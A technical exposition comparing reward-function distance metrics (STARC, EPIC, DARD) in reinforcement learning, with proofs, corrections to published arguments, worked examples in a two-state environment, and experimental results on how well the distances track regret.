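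Now take the two policies at opposite ends of a diameter of the ball, in the plane of the two reward directions and at right angles to R2's direction. They tie under R2, so the agent may move from either one to the other. Under R1, their values differ by

‖p(R1)‖ · ε · sin θ,

where p(R1) is the projection of c(R1) onto X. We name the better of the two π1 and the other π2.

Two replacements finish the proof. The length ‖p(R1)‖ is a norm on Im(c), and so is the range of J, so there is a positive constant ℓ3 such that the length is at least ℓ3 times the range. We also choose ℓ1 small enough that ℓ1·d never exceeds π/2, and use the fact that sin x ≥ 2x/π for x between 0 and π/2. The result is

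L = ε · ℓ1 · ℓ2 · ℓ3 · 2/π.

If R2 is trivial, the worst-case regret is 1, so L must also be small enough that L·d(R1,R2) ≤ 1. Such an L exists because every STARC distance has a maximum.

### The constants in the running example

With two states and two actions, the occupancy measures form a kite in a plane. Its corners correspond to the four deterministic policies, and its diagonals are the vectors u and v, with lengths 2 and √5. The largest circle inside the kite has diameter ε = 1.44.

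For the standard metric, half the L2 distance is sin(θ/2), so we can take ℓ1 = π/2. The minimal canonicalization maps into X, so ℓ2 = 1. With VAL for the uniform policy, the tilt would reduce ℓ2 to 0.89. The largest extent of the kite in any direction is √5, so ℓ3 = 1/√5, or 0.45. Multiplying these gives L = 0.65.

| Pair | Distance | Worst-case regret | Regret divided by distance | Regret guaranteed by L = 0.65 |
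|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and −A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| A and A + 0.1B | 0.049 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.03 |

The ratio falls for distant pairs because regret can't exceed 1. A and −A are at distance 1 and have a regret of 1, so L can't be above 1. Checking all other directions in the plane shows that L = 1 works here. Since the best possible U is 2.40, the worst-case regret in this environment is always at least the distance and at most 2.40 times the distance. The constants from the two proofs give a wider interval, from 0.65 to 4.46 times the distance.

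For A and A + 0.1B, the two policies at the ends of the circle's diameter lose 0.079 of the range, close to the true maximum of 0.10. Most of the remaining slack comes from using constants that must work for every pair of rewards. The proof replaces sin x with 2x/π, although sin x is almost equal to x for a small angle. It also divides by the kite's largest extent, although the range of J under A corresponds to a direction in which the kite is narrow.

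### Errors in the published proof

Apart from the zero reward, Im(s), the set of standardized rewards, is the surface of the unit ball of n. It isn't convex, because the point halfway between s(A) and s(B) lies inside the ball. Skalse and colleagues write that Im(s) is convex, but Skalse and Abate correct this in their 2024 restatement, calling it the boundary of a convex set. The result doesn't change, because the trigonometry only requires the ball to be convex.

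For the step that projects onto the set of occupancy measures, both versions also cite the lemma that turns distance into an angle instead of the next one, about invertible maps. Both also describe the two tied policies as having equal dot products with the projection of R1, which would make the loss zero. This should be R2, and the surrounding text and the calculation make the intended meaning clear.

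The published argument has a more serious gap when the rewards point in nearly opposite directions. It uses a lower bound θ' ≤ π/2 on θ to conclude that the loss is at least ‖p(R1)‖·ε·sin θ', but this can fail when θ exceeds π/2, because the sine decreases there. For A and −A, θ is π, and any two policies that tie under −A also tie under A. The chosen policies therefore lose nothing, although the worst-case regret is 1.

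We can repair this by choosing different policies when θ is above 90 degrees. We take π1 and π2 to be the ends of the ball's diameter along R1's direction, with π1 at the end that R1 ranks higher. R2 then ranks π2 above π1, because its direction makes an obtuse angle with R1's. The loss is ‖p(R1)‖·ε, the largest that any two policies in the ball can produce, so the bound holds with the same L. For A and −A, the loss is 0.81 of the range. The theorem is therefore still true, although the 2024 restatement doesn't close this gap.

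### Any two sound and complete distances are equivalent

Suppose d1 and d2 are both sound and complete, with constants U1 and L1 for the first and U2 and L2 for the second. Let R1 be non-trivial. Since d1 is complete and d2 is sound,

L1·d1(R1,R2) ≤ r ≤ U2·d2(R1,R2).

So d1 is at most U2/L1 times d2. Exchanging the roles of d1 and d2 gives the other half, and together

(L2/U1)·d2(R1,R2) ≤ d1(R1,R2) ≤ (U2/L1)·d2(R1,R2).

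If R1 is trivial but R2 isn't, we swap them, which leaves both distances unchanged. If both rewards are trivial, the extra clause makes both distances 0. The result would fail without this clause, and the altered standard metric is a counterexample. Hence d1 and d2 are bilipschitz equivalent, so each lies within a constant factor of the other.

All STARC metrics are therefore equivalent to each other and to any other sound and complete distance. If a reward learning algorithm converges to the intended reward under one of these distances, it converges under all of them, and at the same rate up to a constant. A researcher can therefore prove convergence with whichever metric makes the algebra easiest.

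Skalse and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the equivalence: "we should not expect it to be possible to significantly improve upon them". They also call their work essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. Both claims depend on how much a constant factor matters.

### How much a constant can hide

The constants may depend on the environment, and they can be extreme. Suppose an agent starts in a common state with probability 0.999 and in a rare one with probability 0.001. In either state it chooses left or right once, then moves to a final state where it earns nothing more. R1 gives a reward of 1 for going left in the common state. R2 gives a reward of 1 for going left in either state.

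The L2-minimal form of R1 has ½ for left and −½ for right in the common state, and zeros elsewhere. That of R2 has these values in both states. The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the standard distance is 0.38. Yet the two rewards are almost interchangeable. An agent that optimises R2 can gain at most 0.001 in the rare state, so it can give up at most 0.001 in the common one. The worst-case regret is about 0.001, whichever reward the designer wants. L therefore can't exceed about 0.003 in this environment, and it goes to 0 as the rare state becomes rarer.

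The proof's ε is small for the same reason. No policy can change how often the agent visits the rare state, so the occupancy measures extend only 0.0014 in the direction of that choice, and the ball can't be wider than that. The standard metric is complete here, but it still produces the kind of false alarm that completeness was supposed to rule out.

The STARC metric that uses the range of J both to normalize and to measure distance does far better on this pair, giving a distance of 0.002. By the theorem, the two metrics are always within a constant factor of each other, but on this pair they differ by a factor of about 190, so choosing a different STARC metric can be a large improvement.

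This range-based metric is sound with U = 1. It is also complete with L = ½ in every environment. To prove completeness for two non-trivial rewards, let w be the occupancy measure of π1 minus that of π2. Write J1^S(w) and J2^S(w) for the dot products of w with s(R1) and s(R2). Switching from π1 to π2 causes a loss of J1^S(w), and the agent may switch if J2^S(w) ≤ 0. The set of all such w is convex because the set of occupancy measures is convex, and it contains −w whenever it contains w.

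Let D be the distance. By definition, some w has J1^S(w) − J2^S(w) = D. Let t be the size of J2^S(w), which is at most 1 because both rewards now have a range of 1.

- If J2^S(w) = t, let z be the best policy's occupancy measure minus the worst's, under R2. The difference (w − tz)/(1 + t) leaves J2^S unchanged. Its loss is at least D/(1 + t), since J1^S(z) is at most 1.
- If J2^S(w) = −t, let z be the best minus the worst under R1. The difference (w + tz)/(1 + t) has a J2^S of at most 0, and its loss is exactly D/(1 + t).

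Because t is at most 1, the loss is at least D/2 in both cases, so the worst-case regret lies between half the distance and the full distance. The factor of ½ can't be improved, because A and −A are at distance 2 under this metric and have a regret of 1. Swapping the intended and learned rewards therefore changes the worst-case regret by at most a factor of two, unless one of them is trivial.

The standard metric has no such guarantee, but it needs only linear algebra and no search for the best and worst policies.

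### Which regret the bounds refer to

Uniqueness also depends on regret being defined over all pairs of policies. Let C be the earlier reward with the same best policy as A, which gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 1 for staying in state 2. An agent that is optimal for C loses nothing under A. But the standard distance between A and C is 0.31, and the worst-case regret is 0.67 because C gives the same value to staying everywhere and moving everywhere, while under A moving everywhere is worse by two thirds of the range.

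The distance between A and C is a useful warning to a designer who may stop training early, but it misleads one who is sure that training will reach the optimum. A distance that gave a lower bound on the regret between optimal policies would have to be 0 for A and C, which is not true of any STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics. In his later summary of the paper, Skalse claims only that STARC metrics capture "one informative way of formalising" similarity.

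## Why the EPIC and DARD canonicalizations fall short

The earlier distances EPIC and DARD are neither sound nor complete, because their canonicalizations remove potential shaping but not S'-redistribution. Every distance that is both sound and complete lies within a constant factor of the STARC metrics, but EPIC and DARD do not.

### EPIC's canonicalization and distance

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Gleave and colleagues fix one distribution over states and one over actions, without reference to any environment. Let S and S' be independent random states from the first distribution and A a random action from the second. Then

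C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

Write m(s) for E[R(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving s, and M for the average of m over all states. The formula becomes

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Each added term cancels one effect of shaping. Raising the potential Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s,a,s') and m(s) by 1, and the two changes cancel because the formula subtracts m(s). Raising Φ(s') by 1 raises the reward by γ and lowers γm(s') by γ. Only constants remain, and the last term removes them.

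The constants cancel only if S and S' have the same distribution. Otherwise, as Nyanhongo and colleagues point out, a residue of γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')] remains. This residue is harmless by itself because it is the same for every transition and EPIC's final step ignores constants. Problems arise when the averages come from samples that cover different next states for different s.

EPIC's map is an EPIC-like canonicalization. It is linear because it only adds and averages entries of R. The terms it adds to R form a shaping term with potential m(s) + γM/(1 − γ). For reward A, this potential is 0.125 in state 1 and 0.375 in state 2. Rewards that differ by shaping have the same output, and the converse holds because each output is a shaped version of its input.

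The map is not a canonicalization function in the STARC sense, because m(s) averages over all next states, including those the agent can't reach. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for the impossible transition of choosing to stay in state 1 and landing in state 2. Then m(1) rises by 1/4 and M by 1/8, so the output for the possible transition of moving from state 1 to state 2 falls by 0.3125. Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward of one transition from x to x' under action u by λ changes the shaping by at most λ(1 + γp(x))·p(u)·p(x'), where p is the probability under the chosen distributions. They therefore recommend broad distributions, so that no single transition has much influence.

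EPIC's last step is to compute the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over random transitions from a coverage distribution. If that distribution draws S, A and S' independently, as the canonicalization does, every canonical reward has mean zero and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Pearson distance is then half the L2 distance between the normalized canonical rewards, weighted by the coverage distribution. Apart from the weights, EPIC and the standard STARC metric therefore differ only in how they canonicalize rewards.

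That step makes a large difference. With uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between A and B is 0.77, and the distance between A and a copy of A with a reward of a million on an impossible transition is 0.72. The standard STARC distances are 0.80 and 0, respectively.

### A regret bound that scales with the size of the reward

Gleave and colleagues do prove a regret bound. Let π1 and π2 be optimal for R1 and R2, and let κ be a constant such that κ times the coverage probability of each transition is at least its probability under either policy at any time step. Then

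J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ 16κ · ‖R1‖ · d(R1,R2)/(1 − γ).

With uniform coverage, κ is at most |S|²|A|, which is 8 in the running example, so the bound for reward A is 256 times the EPIC distance. This bound exceeds the range of J, which is 1.5, unless the distance is below 0.006.

Skalse and colleagues generalize the bound. For every EPIC-like metric there is a constant U such that, whenever J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

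J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · ‖R1‖ · d(R1,R2).

This covers all pairs of policies, and the same U works for every transition function and starting distribution. The proof follows the soundness proof for STARC metrics except for the last step, which fails for maps that remove only potential shaping. Here the proof instead uses the weaker fact that a linear map can lengthen a vector by at most a constant factor. For EPIC with uniform distributions in the running example, that factor is √1.25 and U is about 8.9, much less than 256.

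Both bounds measure the loss relative to ‖R1‖ rather than the range of J1. They therefore allow two rewards to be close under EPIC even when one leads to the worst possible outcome under the other.

### EPIC is not sound

Suppose we add K, in both A and −A, to the reward for choosing to stay in state 1 but landing in state 2. The agent can never collect K because this transition is impossible, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders for every K. Their worst-case regret and standard STARC distance both stay at 1, but their EPIC distance falls towards zero as K grows.

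| K | EPIC, uniform over all transitions | EPIC, uniform over possible transitions | L2 norm of the reward | Norm × first EPIC column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 10.05 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 100.00 | 1.17 |

The shared K dominates both canonical rewards, so they point in nearly the same direction. The regret bound fails for every constant U because the regret stays at 1 while the distance goes to 0. The generalized bound still holds because the norm grows as fast as the distance shrinks, as the last column shows.

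The coverage distribution in the third column contains only the four possible transitions, as a user might choose to keep impossible ones out of the comparison. This restriction slows the decline but doesn't stop it, since K still enters through m(1) and M.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no EPIC-like metric is sound in any environment, using the same idea as in the table. Take a non-trivial reward R and a non-zero trivial reward T, both in the image of the map. T doesn't affect how policies are ranked, so εR + T and −εR + T rank them in opposite orders and have a regret of 1 for every ε > 0. As ε shrinks, both rewards approach the normalized T after normalization, so the distance between them goes to 0. Such a T exists in every environment with at least two states, including random ones where every transition is possible.

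The published version chooses R from a subspace that supposedly contains no trivial reward except zero. For EPIC in the running example, that subspace has four dimensions, but only two dimensions of a reward affect how it ranks policies. The subspace therefore contains nonzero trivial rewards. Requiring R to be non-trivial fixes this problem.

### EPIC is not complete

For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues use two rewards that differ only in which next state earns more. Both are zero except after one action a in one state s1:

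- R1 gives 1 for landing in s1 and ε for landing in s2.
- R2 gives ε for landing in s1 and 1 for landing in s2.

Here ε is positive and not equal to 1. Under either reward, all that matters is how often the agent takes action a in state s1. The expected reward for doing so may differ between R1 and R2, but under any transition function it is positive for both or zero for both. The two rewards therefore rank policies the same way in every environment. But R2 can't be obtained from R1 by shaping and scaling, so every EPIC-like metric assigns them a positive distance. In the running example, with staying in state 1 as the action and ε = 0.1, the EPIC distance is 0.74, almost as large as the distance between A and B.

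This pair is a problem for EPIC because the difference between R1 and R2 doesn't matter in any environment, so unknown dynamics can't justify the result. The equivalence of R1 and R2 is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is the only safe additive change when the dynamics are unknown. The theorem says that any other change is unsafe for some reward in some environment, and R1 is not one of those rewards.

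The problem is hard to repair while keeping the map linear. To put R1 and R2 at distance 0, the map would have to send R1 − kR2 to zero for some positive k. That difference is not trivial in every environment, so the new distance would wrongly treat it as trivial.

### DARD's canonicalization

EPIC's averages also cause a practical problem because they include rewards for impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room, which are absent from a learned reward function's training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, tested EPIC on a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on feasible transitions and random noise on all others. In a navigation task with bouncing balls, policies trained on this reward did as well as policies trained on the shaped reward itself, but its EPIC distance from the true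 reward was about 0.6.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), put it at 0. DARD uses a transition model τ to choose the next states:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

Here S' comes from τ(s,A) and S'' from τ(s',A). The distance is again the Pearson distance between the outputs.

The first two averages use only possible transitions, but the last can include impossible ones because it pairs S', a successor of s, with S'', a successor of s'. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the learned rewards in their experiments were relatively insensitive to it. Drawing S'' from the successors of S' instead would not work. Under shaping, the first average adds γ²E[Φ(S'')] and the last subtracts it, and these terms cancel only if S'' has the same distribution in both.

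The cancellation holds for any transition model, so even a poor model won't make DARD distinguish two rewards that differ only by shaping. But a poor model can hide real differences. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions. With that model, DARD may miss a difference in the rewards for collisions unless the comparison data include collisions.

Another problem is that subtracting the rewards of nearby transitions leaves mostly noise when all the actions available in a state earn nearly the same reward. In a maze task, the DARD distance that Wulfe and colleagues measured between the true reward and a learned one fell from 0.195 with short time steps to 0.016 with steps five times as long.

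### What DARD's map does to a reward

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's output need not be a shaped version of its input, since the last term depends on s and s' together, and that applying the canonicalization twice can change the result. Both problems occur with reward A. The table uses uniform actions and draws the actions behind S' and S'' independently, as in Wulfe and colleagues' algorithm.

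| Transition | A | DARD once | DARD twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Move out of state 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Stay in state 2 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Move out of state 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4375 |

Skalse and colleagues leave open whether R and DARD's version of R always rank policies the same way. The table settles this: they don't. Under A, staying in state 1 and moving out of state 2 ties with moving everywhere. Under the DARD output, the first policy has J = −0.25 and the second has −0.375. (If S' and S'' share one action, which the formula also allows, A keeps its ordering, but a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 doesn't.)

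They also leave open whether rewards with the same output must differ by shaping. In finite environments, such rewards must. If the map sends a reward to zero, the formula expresses that reward through its average for leaving each state plus γ times an average of its own entries. Because γ is below 1, those |S| averages determine the entire reward, so the rewards with zero output form a space of at most |S| dimensions. Shaping terms already span |S| dimensions, so every reward in this space is a shaping term. DARD's map therefore meets two of the three EPIC-like conditions and fails only the one that requires the output to stay in the class of the input.

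### DARD's missing guarantees

Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD is not complete using an example with three states in a cycle. Both actions lead from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1, and γ is 0.9. The rewards R1 and R2 are both zero on all possible transitions. On impossible transitions, R1 gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R2 does the reverse. The agent never earns a reward under R1 or R2, so all policies have the same value under both.

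On an impossible transition, such as from state 1 to itself, the last average in the formula covers another impossible transition and equals ½. The canonicalized R1 is therefore 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for the first action and −0.45 for the second, and the canonicalized R2 has these values swapped. With uniform distributions over all 18 transitions, the DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

This proof depends on Skalse and colleagues' definition of DARD, which draws S and S' independently in the final step, so that impossible transitions count. Wulfe and colleagues sample transitions from the environment instead, and the counterexample then fails because both outputs are zero on the cycle's possible transitions. But the running example shows that DARD is also incomplete in Wulfe and colleagues' version. Adding 10 to A for choosing to stay in state 1 and landing in state 2 doesn't change the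 ranking of policies, yet the new reward's DARD distance from A, measured only on the four possible transitions, is 0.78.

Wulfe and colleagues give no upper bound on regret in terms of DARD distance, and Skalse and colleagues say only that, without a proof, a small DARD distance might go with a large regret. The running example provides a counterexample to such a bound when A is compared with a copy of B that gives −10 for choosing to stay in state 1 and landing in state 2.

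| Transition | DARD output of A | DARD output of B with −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Move out of state 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Move out of state 2 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

The second column is the first plus 0.625 in every row. Their correlation is therefore 1, and the DARD distance is exactly 0 for any coverage of the possible transitions. Yet the best policy for B is one of the worst for A, so an agent trained to optimality on B loses the whole range of J under A. In this setting, DARD can't have even the weaker kind of bound that EPIC has, because the right-hand side would be zero. The example needs a reward function with a particular large value on an impossible transition. This may be rare in practice, but nothing in the training data would prevent a learned reward from having such a value.

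### The case for ignoring the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues developed EPIC for a designer who doesn't know where the agent will be deployed. A transition that is impossible during training may become possible after deployment, so its reward can matter. Wulfe and colleagues concede that, without information about the dynamics, it is justifiable to treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on transitions not yet seen. Their own metric, DARD, assumes that the dynamics stay similar at deployment.

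The rewards that made EPIC look unsound illustrate this. Suppose that, in a new environment, choosing to stay in state 1 takes the agent to state 2. With K = 100, both rewards now give 100 for that choice, and their disagreement about state 2 is small by comparison. The worst-case regret is at most 0.03, so EPIC's distance of 0.012 is a much better guide to regret in this environment than in the old one.

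Gleave and colleagues also compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. One puts a large penalty next to a direct path, and the other doesn't. Both have the same optimal policy when every step succeeds, but the first makes a detour worthwhile if the agent can slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 regardless of the dynamics, whereas training agents on the deterministic grid would make them look interchangeable.

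They then tested transfer in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. They learned several rewards in one version of the maze, then used them to train new policies in a version with the wall moved. Two rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one led to returns of −6.3 and −5.0, about as good as the −6.6 from training on the true reward. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

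How well EPIC distance predicts policy performance depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when computed on transitions from a random policy, but policies trained on it scored about as badly as those from the worst learned reward. Adding transitions from an expert policy raised the distance to 0.40.

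### What a distance without dynamics can guarantee

The generalized bound is the main positive result for distances that don't use τ. Since U is the same for all transition functions, a small EPIC-like distance limits the absolute loss in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. A designer who knows that ‖R1‖ is moderate and how much loss is tolerable can use this bound. But it doesn't limit the loss as a share of what is achievable, and the achievable amount may be tiny in the new environment.

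Gleave and colleagues argue that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. In their example, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so all policies get the same reward. This holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the action, since otherwise the agent can still choose the action with the higher reward. With that restriction, the example proves the stronger claim that no distance ignoring τ can be both sound and complete in every environment.

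Suppose one reward gives 1 for arriving in state 1 and another gives 1 for arriving in state 2. In the running example, they rank policies in opposite orders, so a sound distance between them must be positive. If the next state is instead random and independent of the action, both rewards are trivial, so a complete distance between them must be 0. A distance that does not depend on τ must have the same value in both environments, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

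Soundness alone does not require τ. For example, a distance that is 0 when two rewards differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 otherwise, is sound everywhere with U = 1. But it has the same defect as the crude distance discussed earlier.

### Moving a reward to new dynamics or a new discount

Shaping is harmless under every transition function, but redistribution is harmless only under the one it is defined for, so two rewards at a STARC distance of 0 can disagree after even a tiny change in the dynamics. For example, consider two rewards that equal A except when the agent chooses to stay in state 1 and lands in state 2, where one adds a million and the other subtracts a million. In the running example, staying always succeeds, so the rewards are equivalent and every STARC distance between them is 0. If staying in state 1 instead fails once in a thousand times and the agent lands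 in state 2, the first reward adds an average of 1,000 for trying to stay and the second subtracts 1,000. The two rewards then rank policies in almost opposite orders, and the standard distance under the new dynamics is almost 1. The same construction works for any two different transition functions, however close, because some redistribution that averages to zero under one has a non-zero average under the other.

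EPIC gives these two rewards a distance of almost 1 from the start. The designer would have had warning of the slip from that value, but EPIC gives the same value when the agent never slips.

Neither approach protects against a change of discount. Shaping for one discount adds a real bonus or penalty under another, as in the earlier example of an observer who assumes the wrong discount. EPIC and STARC metrics computed with the first discount are unaffected by this bonus or penalty. EPIC doesn't depend on the transition function or the starting distribution, but its formula contains γ, just as VAL's does.

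A designer who can list the plausible environments can compute a STARC distance for each and take the largest. A small maximum limits regret in every listed environment, relative to what the agent could achieve there. It does not cover environments missing from the list, where EPIC's weaker bound still applies.

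## Computing the distances and how well they track regret

The guarantees for STARC metrics apply to exact distances, which we can compute when an environment is small enough to list all its states. In larger environments we have to estimate the distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off.

### Estimating a STARC distance

Skalse and colleagues give a procedure based on VAL:

1. Fix a policy π, such as the uniform policy, and use it for every reward.
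2. For each reward R, fit a neural network to the value function V of π. After each observed transition, training moves V(s) towards R(s,a,s') + γV(s'). The policy itself never changes.
3. Draw random pairs of a state and an action. For each pair, sample next states and average R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S') over them.
4. Use these averages to estimate the norm of each canonical reward, divide by it, and estimate the distance between the results.

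The procedure needs a way to sample next states, such as a simulator, but it doesn't need their probabilities.

Step 4 works because an L_p norm can be computed from an average. For a vector with n entries, the norm equals n^(1/p) times the p-th root of the mean of |entry|^p. A random sample of entries is enough to estimate the mean, and the factor n^(1/p) cancels if we use the same norm to normalize and to measure the distance. The method therefore also works with continuous states, where the number of entries is infinite.

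The Pearson distance, which EPIC uses, can replace all of step 4 if both canonical rewards have mean zero. Skalse and colleagues subtract the mean first to ensure this. If V is exact and the sampled actions come from π, the mean is already zero, because VAL's output is the advantage function.

Sampling too few next states in step 3 makes the norm too large. For example, if an action earns 4 or 0 with equal probability, the correct average is 2 and its square is 4. With a single next state, the square is 16 or 0, which averages 8. With k next states, the square averages 4 + 4/k. Using a single next state is equivalent to replacing VAL with VALPotential, the version without averaging, and weighting each transition by its probability. This combination did almost as well as VAL in the experiment below.

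Errors in V are harder to avoid. If the network's estimate is too high by e(s) in each state, the canonical reward changes by γE[e(S')] − e(s). This is an averaged shaping term, so the estimated canonical reward still ranks policies correctly, but the distance changes. In the running example, take reward A and its shaped copy, whose values under the uniform policy are 1/4 and −5/4. If the network puts the second value at −1.05, the L2 distance between A and the copy is 0.23 instead of 0. By comparison, the true L2 distance between A and A + 0.1B is 0.096.

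### The experiment in random environments

To test how well different distances predict regret, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Each action had about five likely next states. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, many of them rescaled or shaped. They compared the first reward of each pair with 16 evenly spaced mixtures of the two, ending with the second reward. Without the mixtures, almost all the rewards would have been nearly perpendicular to each other. This gave 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons.

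They tested 222 combinations of a canonicalization, a norm for normalizing and a norm for measuring distance. Their total of 223 distances includes regret itself. To measure regret, they found the best and worst policies for each reward and estimated the policies' returns from 32 simulated episodes. Regret was the loss from using one reward's best policy under the other reward, divided by the range of J and averaged over the two directions.

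The table shows the correlation with regret when the same norm is used to normalize the rewards and to measure the distance between them. The weighted norms multiply each transition's contribution by its probability under τ.

| Canonicalization | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| MinimalPotential | 0.778 | – | 0.815 | – |
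| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, removing potential shaping raises the correlation with regret from 0.618 to about 0.78, whichever method does it. Removing S'-redistribution as well raises it to 0.856. VALPotential uses the same value function as VAL but scores no higher than DARD, so the further gain comes from averaging over next states.

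MinimalPotential, which picks the smallest reward under shaping alone, scores within 0.001 of EPIC for all six ways of measuring the distance after L2 normalization, so choosing the smallest member of a class made almost no difference here. The experiment did not include the minimal canonicalization that also removes redistribution, so we don't know how well that version tracks regret in practice.

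### Why weighting doesn't affect VAL

VAL has the same score with and without weights because its output x(s,a) doesn't depend on the next state. The unweighted norm adds up 32 copies of |x(s,a)|^p, one for each next state. The weighted norm multiplies these copies by probabilities that add up to 1, so their sum is just |x(s,a)|^p. The unweighted norm is therefore 32^(1/p) times the weighted norm for every reward, and a constant factor doesn't change a correlation.

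The argument fails for L∞, where weighting lowers VAL's score from 0.756 to 0.734. Presumably the experiment multiplied each entry by its probability before taking the maximum, which gives more weight to actions with predictable results.

Weighting helps the other canonicalizations because it ignores impossible transitions and plays down unlikely ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may be similar in practice to removing redistribution. The weights have to be used in both normalizing and measuring. VALPotential's correlation is −0.035 when the weighted L1 norm normalizes and the ordinary L1 norm measures. Normalizing then puts no limit on the entries for impossible transitions, and they make up most of the distance.

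### How much better is VAL?

Skalse and colleagues point out that 8 of the 10 best distances use VAL. Weighting changes nothing for VAL, so these eight are two distances listed four times each. Both normalize with L1, and they differ only in whether they measure with L1 or L2. The next distance on their list is DARD with L1 normalization and a weighted L1 distance, at 0.861. It beats VAL with L2 for both normalization and measurement, so the choice of norm can matter as much as the canonicalization.

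Comparing results across all norms strengthens the case for VAL. VAL beats EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations, and its correlation never falls below 0.70 when the rewards are normalized. The other canonicalizations do well with some norms but fail completely with others.

VALPotential with L1 normalization and a weighted L1 distance has the highest correlation, 0.876, but this is only 0.003 above VAL. The published correlations have no error bars, and the 49,152 comparisons come from 192 environments, so the difference is weak evidence that VALPotential is better.

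The experiment also measures regret only between optimal policies, so it doesn't test the regret bounds. It would have recorded a regret of 0 for A and the earlier reward C, a pair whose worst-case regret is 0.67. Pairs like this may account for some of the gap between 0.856 and a perfect correlation. Computing the worst-case regret would have been feasible, since it is a linear program with 128 unknowns for each of the two policies.

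Random rewards may also make VAL look better than it would on learned rewards. Skalse and colleagues drew the reward for each transition independently, and about five sixths of these transitions practically never happen. A reward model trained on real data would probably vary more smoothly between similar transitions, which would leave VAL less noise to remove.

### A test with a robot arm

The second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must move its fingertip to a target. The state has 11 continuous dimensions and the action has 2. Skalse and colleagues fitted V for the uniform policy with a four-layer network and used the L2 norm throughout. They drew states and actions at random and let the simulator supply the next state, so the sample contained no impossible transitions. The table shows the estimated distances from the original reward, on a scale from 0 to 2.

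| Reward | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Original plus a weaker pull towards a second target | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 (perpendicular) | 1.38 |
| Negative of the original | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the distances are poor. An equivalent reward appears to be almost half the maximum distance from the original, and the reward with a second target is much closer to the random reward than to the original.

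Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This would explain the 0.90, but not why the negative reward came out below 2. Independent errors in the fitted value functions would explain both. These errors add unrelated components to the two canonical rewards, which makes the rewards look closer to perpendicular and moves every distance towards 1.41. If this is right, the estimates of 0.90 and 1.71 mean that errors made up between 40 and 55 percent of the squared length of the canonical rewards.

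Skalse and colleagues argue that the noise is not a fundamental problem if the aim is to rank rewards. That is reasonable when the candidates differ a lot, as these four did, but the noise still matters to a designer who wants to turn a distance into a limit on regret or choose between two good candidates. As a precaution, the designer can estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, so the estimate shows how much of the other distances could be noise.

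The appendix also describes a reward that matches the original on possible transitions and is random on all others. This reward would have tested redistribution directly, but the published results don't include it.

### Is fitting a value function too expensive?

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to VAL and VALPotential because both need a value function for each reward. Computing one is iterative, and they say it can be about as complex as policy-learning methods such as value iteration. They find this "somewhat contradictory" in a method meant to avoid policy learning, and they describe the improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal.

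Evaluating one fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, though. In a small environment, V solves a set of linear equations, and one factorization works for every reward, as with the L2-minimal form. Value iteration has to start again for each reward because the best actions depend on the reward.

A fixed policy produces the same transitions whatever the reward is, so someone comparing twenty rewards in a large environment could collect one set of transitions and train a single network with twenty outputs. Learning a policy for each reward requires new experience each time, because the agents end up visiting different states and also have to explore.

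Safety is also less of an obstacle because VAL works with any policy. A hospital could use the one its doctors already follow instead of letting an agent experiment on patients. But VAL needs the results of every action, and the hospital's records would contain little information about treatments the doctors never choose.

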